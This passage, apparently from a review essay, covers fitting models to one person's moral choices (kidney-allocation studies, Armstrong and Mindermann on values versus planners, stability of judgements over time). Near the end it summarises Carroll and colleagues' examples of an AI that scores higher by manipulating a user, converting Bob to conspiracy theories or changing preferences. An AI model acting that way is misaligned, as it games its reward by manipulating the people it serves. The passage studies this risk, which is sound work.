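Designers can weaken the pull toward the group average in several ways. They can replace the normal distribution with one that allows for more outliers, so that the model relies less on the average when someone's answers clearly conflict with it. They can have the model look for clusters, which helps when a group is divided. If half of its members think drinking should count heavily and half think it shouldn't count at all, nobody holds the average view. They can also ask extra questions about the features where a person seems to differ from her group. All of these methods need more of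 her answers, because after eight or 15 it is hard to distinguish an unusual person from an unlucky sample.

The choice of group matters as well. Kim and colleagues suggest the group could be a country or a culture. Two women who gave identical answers would then get different models if one lived in Denmark and the other in Japan. The difference would shrink as they answered more questions, but a woman who moved to Denmark because she disagreed with her neighbours at home might object to being grouped this way.

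### More answers and more flexible models

Much of the progress since 2018 seems to have come from asking each person more questions. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* mentions a food charity in Pittsburgh, where a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees helped design a system for distributing donations. Many of them answered up to 100 comparisons, and the model fitted to each person predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy.

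Cousins and colleagues had even more data per person. They used two studies of kidney choices, one with 15 participants who gave about 383 usable answers each and one with 40 participants who gave about 330 each. They trained each model on 70% of a single participant's answers and tested it on the rest. This let them compare the weighted sum with more flexible models, which matters because people don't always think in weighted sums. In the interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, half of the 20 participants used thresholds or other non-linear rules for some features.

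A decision tree sorts cases by one yes-or-no test at a time, such as "does A have any dependants?" and then "does B drink more than twice a day?". It can represent thresholds and exceptions easily, but five levels of tests can spread 230 answers over 32 branches, leaving about seven in each. A tree also needs many tests to approximate a simple trade-off between years and drinks. A random forest averages many trees, in this case 100, which makes the predictions steadier. A neural network passes the features through layers of simple units and can learn almost any pattern, including one in which drinking matters only for patients without children.

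Cousins and colleagues also built a model of their own. It learns a separate curve for each feature instead of a fixed weight, and one feature can change the curves of the others. They tested all the models on five simulated people as well, who followed various non-linear rules and judged 1,000 comparisons each. These are the average accuracies:

| Model | First study | Second study | Simulated people |
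|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum (logistic regression) | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |
| Random forest | 86% | 85% | 87% |
| Small neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Separate curves | 90% | 90% | 89% |

For real people, the weighted sum did at least as well as the trees, the forest and the neural network, and the curves improved on it by one point at most. The flexible models mostly beat it on the simulated people, who followed non-linear rules and answered about three times as many questions. Flexible models therefore seem to help when a person's judgements follow non-linear rules and there are enough answers to fit the model.

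The second study had little data for fitting a flexible model. The weighted sum has five weights to learn from about 230 training answers. The neural network has two layers of ten units, so if it reads five features for each of two patients, it has 231 adjustable numbers, about one for every answer. A version of Bradley–Terry that calculates the scores with a neural network instead of a weighted sum reached 90% in the first study but only 78% in the second.

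These results don't prove that people's moral judgements are close to linear. In the first study each feature had only three possible values, such as zero, one or two dependants, so a curve could differ only slightly from a straight line. People also sometimes answer the same question differently, so 90% may be close to the best any model could do. Each model learned from only one participant's answers, so the figures don't show how well a model of the average participant would have done. Some of the 90% is surely due to views that nearly everyone shares.

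Kim and colleagues had also suggested getting more information from each answer by recording how long it takes. A quick choice suggests a large difference between the scores, and a slow one suggests a near tie. Cousins and colleagues tried a model from psychology that uses reaction times, and it scored 89% and 88%, slightly below the weighted sum. Reaction times could still be useful for someone who has answered only ten questions, because each piece of evidence matters more when there is so little.

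Cousins and colleagues varied the number of training answers from 10 to 100, and report that their model reached high accuracy with fewer answers than its rivals. It did so partly because they restricted its curves. Each curve can only rise or only fall, so if one dependant counts in a patient's favour, a second can't count against him. This is a sensible assumption about most people, but it is also another form of borrowing from the group. Someone might rank a patient with one child above a patient with none, but give less priority to a patient with five, who has enough relatives to step in. A model with this restriction would get her view wrong no matter how many questions she answered.

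## Why a model can predict choices and still miss the reasons

Suppose two programs model the same woman's views about kidney patients. One adds 0.6 points to a patient's score for each dependant, and the other adds 1.2 points if the patient has any dependants. Both add 0.08 points for each year of life the transplant would give. If every patient in her survey has either no dependants or two, the programs give each patient the same score, so no test on those patients can show which program is right about her.

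Then the hospital has to choose between two patients who don't fit that pattern:

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Dependants | 4 | 1 |
| Years of life gained | 10 | 20 |
| Score at 0.6 for each dependant | 2.4 + 0.8 = 3.2 | 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2 |
| Score at 1.2 for having any | 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0 | 1.2 + 1.6 = 2.8 |

The program that counts dependants scores A higher, which in a Bradley–Terry model gives a 73% chance that she chooses A. The program that only checks for dependants scores B higher, which gives A a 31% chance. The programs also describe different moral views. In the first, each person who relies on a patient strengthens the patient's claim, while in the second it only matters whether the patient would leave anyone behind.

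Adding patients with one dependant to the survey would help, but slowly. When two patients are identical except that one has two dependants and the other has one, the counting program predicts that she will choose the patient with two 65% of the time, and the other program predicts 50%. She would have to answer roughly 70 such questions, on average, before her answers favoured the right program by 20 to 1. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* suggests asking people for the number that would make two patients equal. If she were asked how many years B must gain to have as strong a claim as A, the counting program would predict 32.5 and the other would predict 10. One answer could be enough to tell the programs apart, although people sometimes weigh features differently when they fill in a number than when they choose.

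### Values plus a way of deciding

The right question solves the problem with the dependants, but no record of choices can solve a deeper version of it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that a person's behaviour cannot be uniquely divided into what she values and how she decides. They call the way of deciding a "planner". It takes in values and outputs behaviour, and it includes all of the person's good sense, mistakes and biases.

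Take the woman who buys eggs from hens that live outdoors. Her receipts fit all of these explanations:

- She values the welfare of hens and chooses the eggs that serve it best.
- She values the suffering of hens and always chooses the eggs that are worst by her own standards.
- She values nothing and has a fixed habit of buying those eggs.

Watching her in more shops won't help, because each explanation can fit her choices in every possible shop. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the ambiguity remains even if the observer already knows what she would do in any situation. Their short proof pairs any set of values with a planner that ignores those values and always outputs what she does.

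A program that only has to copy her shopping can use any of the three explanations, but a program that tries to get her more of what she values needs the right one. It would look for hens with better lives if it accepted the first explanation, but it would buy from the farm that treats hens worst if it thought she was pursuing suffering badly. The result therefore matters for a model of what she would judge if she were informed and unbiased, because the model has to know which of her choices were mistakes before it can correct them. Armstrong and Mindermann also use an earlier theorem to show that if a program can't rule out any values, then whatever it does, some candidate values make its loss at least half the largest loss any program could cause.

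### Why the simplest explanation doesn't settle it

An observer who rejects the explanation about suffering as perverse and prefers a simpler one could still get the woman's values wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given thing. Any explanation of the woman's behaviour has to reproduce that behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program that does so. Suppose that program has 10,000 lines. The explanation "She values nothing and behaves like this" needs those lines plus a few more to set her values to zero, so it is about as simple as an explanation can be.

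Reversing an explanation also adds only a few symbols to it. With a minus sign in front of her values and another in front of her planner, she wants the opposite and pursues it backwards, so her behaviour stays the same.

The explanation that most people would accept is probably longer than the one without values. In that explanation, she cares about hens, colourful packaging sometimes fools her, and she buys cheap eggs when her son needs money because she cares about him, not by mistake. This sorts her behaviour into values and errors, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sorting requires information that the behaviour doesn't contain. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's values would have to specify the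 size of every such distortion. Their claim that the reasonable explanation is longer is a conjecture, since nobody has formally defined a reasonable explanation.

The argument may prove too much. Physicists divide the history of the universe into laws and starting conditions, and they find real laws even though a "law" that listed everything that ever happened would reproduce the same history. Perhaps the shortest program for the woman's behaviour also contains a part that works like a set of values, and someone could look for it. This is a fair objection to the conjecture, but it doesn't deal with the minus signs. Two theories that always make the same predictions are equally useful to a physicist, but a program that acts for the woman would buy different eggs depending on which explanation it adopted.

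Looking inside the person might help reveal their reasons. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards would beat her hand, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls instead of folding. She may want the money and expect to win because of the probabilities. Or she may be trying to seduce Bob by letting him win, and expect to lose because of his confidence. Either of these opposite motives would lead her to call.

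If someone could see that Alice decided using only the cards, the money explanation would look right. But to see that, they would need to know which parts of her brain represented the cards and which represented Bob's manner. Steven Byrnes similarly asked, in a comment to Armstrong, whether even a perfect model of a brain would help without a function that reads off the person's beliefs, preferences and biases.

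### How far modest assumptions go

Nobody seriously believes that the woman wants hens to suffer. People judge each other's values all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone. One such assumption is that people mostly do things that make sense given what they want. Designers can build this assumption into a program, which is enough to rule out the perverse explanation of the eggs.

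Assumptions that also identify ordinary mistakes are harder to find. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. She probably underestimated the work, as people usually do. A program that only allows for random errors can't distinguish this from the opposite mistake, in which she overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later. A program that assumes she overvalues immediate rewards might infer that she enjoys writing late at night, and could then delete her draft so that she can enjoy writing it again.

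Shah and colleagues tried to get a program to learn a person's biases from data instead of assuming particular ones. Their simulated people moved around a grid where some squares were desirable and others harmful. Some people could see only nearby rewards, some misjudged the risk of slipping, and some gave in to a small reward on the way to a large one. The program had to work out how desirable each square was to them.

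Shah and colleagues assumed that a person decides in the same way across similar tasks. This alone doesn't rule out someone who holds the opposite values and consistently acts against them, so they also assumed either that the person is close to rational or that the program is given her values for some of the tasks. A neural network then learned how the person decides, and the program searched for the values that would make this network reproduce her behaviour.

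In the experiments, learning the biases could work better than assuming the wrong ones. But the neural network was an imperfect planner, and its errors outweighed the benefit of learning the biases, so an exact planner with a slightly wrong model of the person did better. This may partly reflect the limits of the neural planners available in 2019. Still, the simulated tasks were far simpler than a moral decision, and the program had help that a real observer might not get.

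*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found that treating a systematically biased person as if she made only random errors could give worse results than ignoring her behaviour and keeping the initial guess about her values. It also found that a biased person can reveal more about her values than a perfectly rational one, as long as the program has the right model of her biases. For example, a perfect chooser reveals only which of two patients she ranks higher, but if another person makes more mistakes when she values the patients almost equally, her mistakes also reveal how close they are.

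The transplant surgeon, who picks the white patient in 70 close calls out of 100, is a hard case for these assumptions. A program that assumes people are close to rational will lean towards interpreting her choices as evidence of racist values, because she makes fewer mistakes under that interpretation.

The program could correct this by using cases in which her aim is known. If the hospital asks her only to pick the patient with the better tissue match, and she still picks white patients too often, that is evidence that race distorts her judgement. But the program could apply this evidence to her other decisions only if race distorts them in the same way, and Shah and colleagues point out that people probably have different biases in different tasks.

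### Asking the person

The surgeon could also say that race shouldn't count. Technically, Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies, because speaking is behaviour too, and someone who always misreported her values could use the same words. But most people who take part in a survey about kidneys probably mean what they say.

The more practical worry is that people don't know their own reasons very well. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which people assessed their own values differently depending on the order of the questions, and in which people partly overlooked their own biases. In another study, participants said which choice in a puzzle was rational, and some reversed their answer after hearing an argument for the other side. So a person's account of her reasons is useful evidence, but not conclusive.

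*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* gives some idea of how useful that evidence is. Between January and July 2024, the researchers interviewed 20 people in the United States and asked them to imagine helping a hospital committee write rules for allocating kidneys. The participants said which features of a patient should count, then explained their choices in three comparisons between patients. The interviewer built the first comparison from two features the participant had called relevant, with each feature favouring a different patient. The other two comparisons were the same for everyone, chosen because people in an earlier study had often changed their answers to them.

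Apart from the non-linear rules that half of the participants used, the researchers found that four changed their opinions during the interview and six voiced uncertainty about their judgements. Many also used what psychologists call heuristics, which are rules that ignore some of the information to make a decision easier. This is what one would expect from a brain that can't work through every combination. The shortcuts included:

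- Ignoring small differences. One participant set aside a two-year difference in waiting time because the patients also differed by five years of life gained.
- Thresholds. Three participants cared whether a patient had dependants but not how many. One of them said that for one child or two, "the suffering is enormous in both situations". Others counted waiting time only from about five years, after the interviewer told them that patients on dialysis live for 5 to 10 years on average.
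- A fixed order. One participant looked at years of life first, and at dependants only if the years were close.
- A single deciding feature in hard cases. In the same comparison, one participant went by years of life, and another decided that the advantages cancelled out and went by waiting time.
- Points. One participant gave patient A three points and patient B two, then added that dependants and years of life should count for more.

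Even participants who agreed that a feature mattered could disagree about why. Some valued waiting time because it suggested urgency, some because it showed how long a patient had suffered, and some because they thought whoever had waited longest should come first. These reasons probably lead to the same choice for most patients, but they don't for Joseph and Martin, because Joseph has waited longer and Martin has been ill longer.

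Heavy drinking divided participants in a similar way. Some thought it relevant because it might damage the new kidney, others because they held patients responsible for damaging the old one. If a patient stopped drinking five years ago, the first reason is much weaker, but the second may not be.

The interviews also show the limits of participants' stated reasons. Most participants said that giving each feature a weight described their thinking well, but they could say only which features weighed more, not by how much. Many confused how they had decided with the policy they would recommend. One participant said that a patient's working hours after the transplant shouldn't matter, but then got "caught up" on them because they seemed to indicate quality of life. Participants' comments while choosing were usually more informative than their later descriptions of their method.

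The interviews show that many people describe their reasoning in ways that a weighted sum can't express, and that different people describe different rules. But these explanations aren't a reliable record of what produced the choices. The interviewers couldn't detect considerations that a participant never mentioned, and three comparisons are too few to test whether someone's stated rule predicts her other choices. Two of the three were also unusually hard, which may have encouraged shortcuts that people wouldn't use in easier cases.

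### A model built from shortcuts

The model by Cousins and colleagues is designed to represent such rules by learning a separate curve for each feature. First, an "editing rule" transforms each feature into the form the person uses. For example, the rule for dependants might turn 0 into 0 and every other number into 1.2. A rule for years of life might rise steeply and then level off, and a rule for a feature the person ignores would always output zero. A combining rule then turns the edited features into a choice, for example by adding them up for each patient and applying the Bradley–Terry formula to the difference between the patients' totals.

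Cousins and colleagues derive this structure from several conditions, or axioms, about how choices fit together. Two are mild conditions that also support the Bradley–Terry model. One concerns the order of presentation, and the other concerns calculating a third probability from two others. A further, technical condition is that for any patient and any probability, some possible rival exists against whom the person would choose that patient with that probability. Together, these conditions imply that the person acts as if each patient had a score and only the difference between scores mattered.

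A further condition is that the combined effect of changing two features must follow from the effect of each change alone, for example when a patient gains a dependant and also moves up the waiting list. The score must then be a sum of separately edited features. This condition fails for someone who cares about dependants only when the patient is young, so Cousins and colleagues also offer a looser one that lets some features change the editing rules for others. In that person's model, the patient's age would determine which rule applies to dependants.

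These are weaker assumptions than a weighted sum, but they still exclude some of the shortcuts from the interviews. Suppose someone ignores any difference of two years or less in waiting time and goes by years of life instead. If the difference is larger, she chooses whoever has waited longer:

| Patient | Years waiting | Years of life gained |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 10 |
| B | 2 | 12 |
| C | 0 | 14 |

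She chooses B over A and C over B, because the differences in waiting are small enough to ignore. But she chooses A over C, because A has waited four years longer. No set of scores can put C above B, B above A and A above C. The editing rules can't express her method, because they transform each patient's waiting time without reference to the other patient's.

Counting how many features favour each patient can produce the same kind of circular preferences. Cousins and colleagues simulated five people, one of whom decided by counting features. That was the only simulated person for whom the two-stage model didn't beat the weighted sum and the neural network.

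Whether this is a defect depends on what the model is meant to capture. A model of what she says when asked should include the circle. But if someone showed her the circle, she might well decide that one of her choices was wrong, so a model of her views after reflection should probably leave it out. Cousins and colleagues describe their axioms as characterising an ideal decision process, and ask whether a model that follows the axioms matches the process people actually use or an idealised version of it.

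Accuracy is little help in choosing between explanations. The two-stage model was at most one percentage point more accurate than the weighted sum on real participants, and was clearly more accurate only on simulated ones.

One real participant shows how models with similar accuracy can give different explanations. The two-stage model predicted this participant's choices 78% of the time and the weighted sum 76%, a gap well within the variation between repeated tests. In both models, dependants and drinking mattered most. But in the two-stage model, having one dependant rather than none made a large difference, a second added little, and years of life mattered only when a patient had no dependants. The weighted sum showed neither of these patterns. A decision tree showed both, even though it was the least accurate of the three models, at 70%.

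Nobody asked this participant whether the apparent patterns were real. Cousins and colleagues could check their model's account only for simulated people, whose rules they had written. One of these people gave one point each to the patient who would gain more years of life, any patient with dependants, and any patient who had waited more than six years. The model learned the jump at the first dependant and the jump after six years, which was difficult to see in the weighted sum or the tree. This is evidence that the method can recover such rules when they exist, but it doesn't establish that real people follow them. Cousins and colleagues say that the model's explanations still need testing with users.

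### When the reasons matter

If a model's verdicts matched the woman's in every possible case, better reasons couldn't improve its predictions. But designers test models on a limited range of cases. Process fidelity helps prediction mainly by making a match more likely outside that range, as with the patient who has four dependants. Designers could often get the same benefit by testing more varied cases, which is probably easier when they know what to vary. But they can't vary a feature nobody has thought of.

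Reasons also determine what should change a verdict. Suppose two models of the unconscious woman both predict she would refuse the operation, the first because she would hate to depend on her daughter and the second because the operation usually fails. If the hospital then offers a technique that usually works, only the second model should change its verdict, though the two could have agreed on every earlier test.

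The same example shows why a correct verdict may need a correct justification. The daughter will want to know why the model's answer is no. If the stated reason is dependence, she might answer that the two of them had discussed this and agreed that she would provide the care. She can't usefully challenge the verdict if the reason she is given isn't the one that produced it. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* cites research that found that people expect AI to justify moral decisions to the same extent as humans.

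A model that is easy to read may still misrepresent a person's reasons. A weighted sum might add 0.6 points for each dependant, but that is a false account of a woman who only cares whether there are any. With a neural network, other software usually has to produce an explanation afterwards, and that explanation may not describe how the network reached its verdict.

Fields like kidney allocation also lack an independent set of correct answers, so Cousins and colleagues argue that the person has to understand and evaluate the model's decision process to validate it. She could look at the curve for dependants and say that a second child should count as much as the first. This would be a useful check, though her opinion of the curve is one more stated reason, with the same weaknesses as the others. Cousins and colleagues think accurate prediction may be enough for an online shop's recommendations.

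Trust is a weaker argument for process fidelity. One interviewed participant worried about AI systems because "They don't have my thought process", and a model that gives familiar reasons would understandably be more reassuring. But it could give familiar reasons and still be wrong about a particular case, so reassurance isn't evidence of accuracy. It would be better to base trust on tests of both the verdicts and the reasons.

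Some participants wouldn't have wanted an exact copy of their thinking. Three felt conflicted about features on which they considered themselves biased and imagined that an AI could be more objective, for instance because being a parent affected how they valued dependants. Another participant was in "a spot of indecisiveness", according to the interview transcript, and chose the patient who would live longer. A model that recorded this as a firm belief about the value of extra years would reproduce the choice but misrepresent the person. The participant who thought that losing a parent is equally terrible for one child or two had a moral reason for using a threshold, so a faithful model of that participant should use one too.

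## How far people agree with their own earlier judgements

The methods for fitting a model treat all of a person's answers as evidence about one set of values. Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, argue that people don't have a single set of values. According to the research they cite, the brain evaluates actions both by attaching a value directly to a kind of action, such as lying, and by estimating the action's consequences. The balance between the two shifts with time, experience and the complexity of the task, so a person can judge the same case differently on different days. Their main example of an artificial moral advisor is Giubilini and Savulescu's, which stores the user's moral criteria and applies them consistently. Liu and colleagues conclude that a user is never free enough of bias to enter her "true" values. She could update the advisor when her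 values changed, but she might follow outdated advice for a while before she noticed the change.

Liu and colleagues question whether an advisor should make people more consistent. They argue that people can represent any situation in several ways, and that no objective standard makes one of them the best. They think this flexibility is valuable because people have to respond to situations they have never met before.

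This seems right about variation between situations, but a model can allow for that. The woman who pays double for eggs, except when her son needs money, has a stable view that a program could learn if it knew about her son. Liu and colleagues think that an advisor able to predict a user's priorities in every situation would amount to artificial general intelligence. That may be true, but a grocery program only needs to handle situations that affect groceries. It is harder to model someone who answers the same question differently when nothing about the case has changed. Researchers can measure how often this happens by asking people the same question again.

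### The same dilemma a week later

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave 288 people six dilemmas in which someone could save five lives by causing one death. Participants rated the act from 1 (definitely should do it) to 7 (definitely should not), with 4 for "neither". They rated the same dilemmas again 6–8 days later, with the characters renamed to make the repetition less obvious.

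On average, 49% of the ratings changed and 14% switched sides, from "should" to "should not" or the reverse. The rate of switching ranged from 8% to 20% across dilemmas. The average switch covered about 3.6 points, so these weren't just small movements around the midpoint. Still, 46% of participants never switched sides, and most of the others did so on only one or two dilemmas.

Judgements about dilemmas like these don't seem unusually unstable, even though the dilemmas are meant to be hard. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) compared these judgements with answers to two general moral questionnaires and found similar stability on three measures.

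Switching sides would not be a problem if people had changed their minds after thinking about the dilemmas during the week. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested this by inviting the same people back for a third week, and analysed the answers of 241 of them. Only 16% said they had changed their mind about a dilemma after thinking about it or discussing it, and these people accounted for about 19% of the switches. Measures of reflective thinking hardly predicted who switched. People who had switched between the first and second weeks were also more likely to switch again, with odds about five times as high. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong take this as evidence against reasoning as the explanation for the switches, because reasoned changes of mind should last.

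Switching back to an earlier answer is evidence of noise, but it doesn't show that few of the changes lasted. Suppose a person has a fixed chance of giving each answer and her answers in different weeks are independent. If her first two answers differ, her usual answer is equally likely to have come first or second, so her third answer is equally likely to match either. If all switches were noise, people would therefore reverse half of them a week later, or slightly fewer if some people moved to "neither". They would reverse none if all switches were permanent changes of mind.

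The reported odds and the average switching rates, 14% and then 12%, imply that people reversed about a third of their switches. This estimate is rough because the odds come from a model that allows for some people and dilemmas being more changeable than others, and the raw share may be higher. Noise probably explains much of the switching, but some changes seem to have lasted at least another week, whether or not people had reasons for them.

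Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also point out that people may not take an online survey as seriously as a real decision. If so, their real-life judgements could be more stable than their ratings.

### Ten sessions of kidney patients

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* repeated its questions many more times. The researchers recruited 30 people for the first study and 82 for the second. Each session included 60 pairs of kidney patients. The same six pairs appeared in every session, and twice per session in the second study. The researchers varied the position of the patients and the order of the features to hide the repetition. They analysed the participants who gave at least 300 answers, 19 in the first study and 52 in the second.

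Some of the repeated pairs were easy, and almost everyone chose the same patient. In the second study, participants departed from their own usual answer to these pairs 1% of the time or less. Other pairs were controversial, such as the choice between a patient who would gain five more years of life and had one more elderly dependant, and a patient who had waited two years longer and would work 20 more hours a week. Participants changed their answers to controversial pairs about 10–18% of the time according to the abstract, though the averages in the paper's tables run from about 10% to 14%. Individuals differed a great deal, with some always choosing the same patient and others splitting their answers evenly.

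Accidental clicks probably explain little of this inconsistency. In the second study, participants were asked to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it in under 2% of cases. Answers that departed from a participant's usual one don't look hasty either. For one controversial pair, participants took an average of 13.7 seconds to give such an answer and 9.1 seconds to give their usual one.

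The best predictor of whether a participant would change her answer was how close the two patients' scores were in a model fitted to her other choices. This suggests that many participants were nearly indifferent between the patients. Someone who thinks two patients have equal claims can choose a different one each day without changing her view. This makes it harder to fit a model, because near ties reveal the most about a person's weights but get the least reliable answers.

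The researchers also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, models from two sessions with the same person made the same prediction for 79.6% of pairs, compared with 73.4% for models of different people. People's judgements therefore seem only slightly closer to their own earlier judgements than to those of strangers.

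But much of the disagreement comes from the small amount of data. When the researchers generated answers from a rule that never changed, models fitted to different sessions still agreed on only 88.6% of pairs, because 60 answers aren't enough to identify the rule exactly. A consistent person with a more complicated rule might well score lower. The models used to compare different people also had an advantage, because each was fitted to all of a participant's sessions instead of one. With equal amounts of data, the gap between people's agreement with themselves and their agreement with others would probably be wider than six points.

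### Stable answers and stable models

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani and colleagues used a similar design with 404 people and up to five sessions, and repeated six pairs twice in each session. Participants departed from their usual answers about 6–20% of the time, least often for the pairs with the fewest trade-offs.

Keswani and colleagues distinguish two kinds of stability. Response stability concerns the repeated questions:

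response stability = times she gave her most common answer / times she saw the question

Someone who chose patient A in nine out of ten presentations has a response stability of 90%. Model stability concerns the pattern behind her answers. The researchers fitted a weighted-sum model to each session and compared the predictions of two such models on 10,000 random pairs:

model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

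If two models agree on 85% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, model stability is (0.85 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.7. The two measures usually rise and fall together, but a person might keep giving the same answers to six familiar pairs while the weights behind her other choices shift.

The researchers divided participants at the median of each measure, which produced four groups:

| Answers | Models | People | Pattern over the sessions |
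|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Used few features and relied increasingly on the most important one |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Showed the same trend but started with more features |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many features and changed little |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used the most features and changed their weights a great deal |

Models trained on each person's own answers were much less accurate for the least stable group than for the most stable group. With a neural version of the Bradley–Terry model, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because no model can predict random answers.

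Predictions also got worse over time. For the least stable group, errors increased with the number of questions since training in three of four tests. Across all participants, models from sessions further apart agreed less, with a correlation of −0.12 between model stability and the time between sessions. (The paper calls this correlation "positive" at one point, but the minus sign fits its conclusion that stability declines.) The effect is small, but the sessions covered only about two weeks. A model meant to represent someone for ten years would have to account for changes that none of these studies could measure.

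### Why self-agreement is not a ceiling

It may seem that no model could agree with a woman more often than she agrees with herself. But suppose that she gives her usual answer to each question 90% of the time and departs from it at random. Two of her answers agree if both are usual or both are unusual:

0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82

Her test–retest consistency is therefore 82%. An exact record of her earlier answers would match her later ones at the same rate, because it includes her unusual answers as well as her usual ones. A model that always predicts her usual answer would do better, matching her later answers 90% of the time.

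The gap can be larger for less consistent people. Someone who gives her usual answer 80% of the time agrees with herself on only 68% of repeats. Researchers sometimes divide the accuracy of a digital twin, a language model that answers as a particular person would, by that person's self-agreement. In the first example, the model would score 110%.

Even the 90% limit on a model's accuracy holds only if the woman's unusual answers are unpredictable. If she mostly gives them late at night, a model that knows the time could do better.

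The studies also calculate inconsistency differently, so their percentages can't be compared directly. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's 14% is the share of cases in which a person's two answers fell on opposite sides, while the kidney studies count how often a person departs from their usual answer. For the controversial pair described above, the average departure rate was also about 14%, but given how much that rate varied between participants, two answers from the same person would differ roughly 20% of the time.

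Response stability also overstates people's consistency when they have answered only a few times, because researchers work out the usual answer afterwards. A participant who tossed a coin for every answer would average a response stability of about 66% after six repeats, although no model could predict more than half of her future answers on average.

A fairer test would ask the woman each question several times and score the model against her most common answer. The model that always predicts her usual answer would then match 97% of the time if she answered each question three times, and 99% if she answered five times. Repeating the questions takes more of her time, and the method doesn't work when she has no usual answer. If she chooses each patient half the time, an accurate model should predict 50–50 rather than pick one.

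### A change of mind or a tired participant

Averaging her answers makes sense if the variation is noise, but it would hide a real change of mind. Keswani and colleagues want models to follow "legitimate" changes, such as those that come from reflection, and ignore arbitrary ones. The two kinds are hard to tell apart in their own data.

In both groups with stable answers, people used fewer features in later sessions. This may be because they had worked out what mattered to them, which would make their later answers better evidence of their views, or because they were saving effort, which would make their earlier answers better evidence. Suppose two participants begin by weighing six features and end by looking only at years of life gained, one because she has decided after 200 comparisons that nothing else should count, and the other because he is bored and wants to finish. If they chose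 the same patient every time, a program given only their choices must produce the same model for both, even though the bored participant would be unhappy to see a hospital use it.

Asking the same question three or more times can help distinguish a lasting change from random fluctuation, but it can't rule out boredom, which can last as long as the survey does. The sessions took about 22 minutes each and were about 45 hours apart on average, so ordinary tiredness would probably have worn off between them. Response times are also ambiguous, because someone may answer quickly out of carelessness or certainty.

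Participants who completed all five sessions rated how much each feature had influenced them. In the groups with stable answers, people tended to report using more features than their choices reflected. Perhaps they still believed that the other features mattered, which would fit fatigue better than a change of mind. But this is weak evidence, because people often misjudge what influenced them.

If the woman is tired, a program that gives more weight to her recent answers would make her worst answers count most.

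Keswani and colleagues therefore recommend collecting people's reasons as well as their choices. A program could show the woman two conflicting answers and ask which one she stands by, and why. Researchers could also randomly give some participants much shorter sessions. If those participants kept using more features, fatigue would be a likely cause of the trend. This would show the average effect of fatigue, but not whether a particular woman was tired.

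### Which self to match

Even when a person really has changed her mind, it is unclear which of her views a model should match. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food. The assistant cannot follow both instructions.

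A model that matches a person's earlier judgements protects her from her own lapses, but it can also hold her to views she has outgrown. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of a user called Charlie. If Charlie starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will encourage them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Similarly, an AI using a moral model fixed at one date would keep buying veal for someone who had since concluded that eating it was wrong.

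Matching what the person thinks at the time avoids this problem, but it can reward a program for changing her. In another of their examples, an AI can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. He hates the first exposure, which scores −100, but it makes him a believer, and he rates each later exposure at +100. Over ten rounds, the program scores −100 + 9 × 100 = 800, so training that maximises the total will favour converting him. Similarly, a grocery program that earned a point whenever the woman approved an order could score higher if she stopped caring about hens, because more orders would then satisfy her.

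Averaging a person's earlier and later judgements may produce a view they never held. If a woman would have paid $4 extra for free-range eggs in January but nothing extra in June, the average is $2. A model of what she would endorse after reflection doesn't have to favour either date, but someone still has to find out what she would conclude.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing between a person's changing preferences and find problems with all of them. Some encourage the AI to influence people in ways they may not want. Others are so cautious that they rule out any action in many situations. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because even without a theory of how to do it, people help friends whose preferences change.

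For a personal moral model, a reasonable default would be to combine a person's answers when they merely fluctuate and to follow her later view when she says she has changed her mind. But this default fails if the program caused the change, and designers could check for that only if they had a record of her views from before she started using it. It also fails for Alice, who gave her first instruction because she expected to change her mind. If her latest view always won, she could not bind herself in advance. The assistant needs to find out whether she now thinks differently about her health or is having the kind of lapse she wanted it to resist, and it can't do that from her order for fast food alone, which would be the same in both cases.

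## Language models as models of one person

A large language model can attempt any moral case that someone can describe in words. A weighted sum fitted to a woman's choices between kidney patients can't help her choose eggs or use a fact about a patient that her survey left out. The language model has also learned from a huge amount of text which moral views tend to go together. If a woman writes that she gave up meat for the sake of animals, the model can guess what she thinks of fur without asking her. Researchers use this ability to build digital twins of real people.

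The same general knowledge makes digital twins hard to assess. A language model can give a plausible answer to almost any moral question without using the woman's data, and that answer will often match hers because people agree about a lot.

### Three ways to personalise a model

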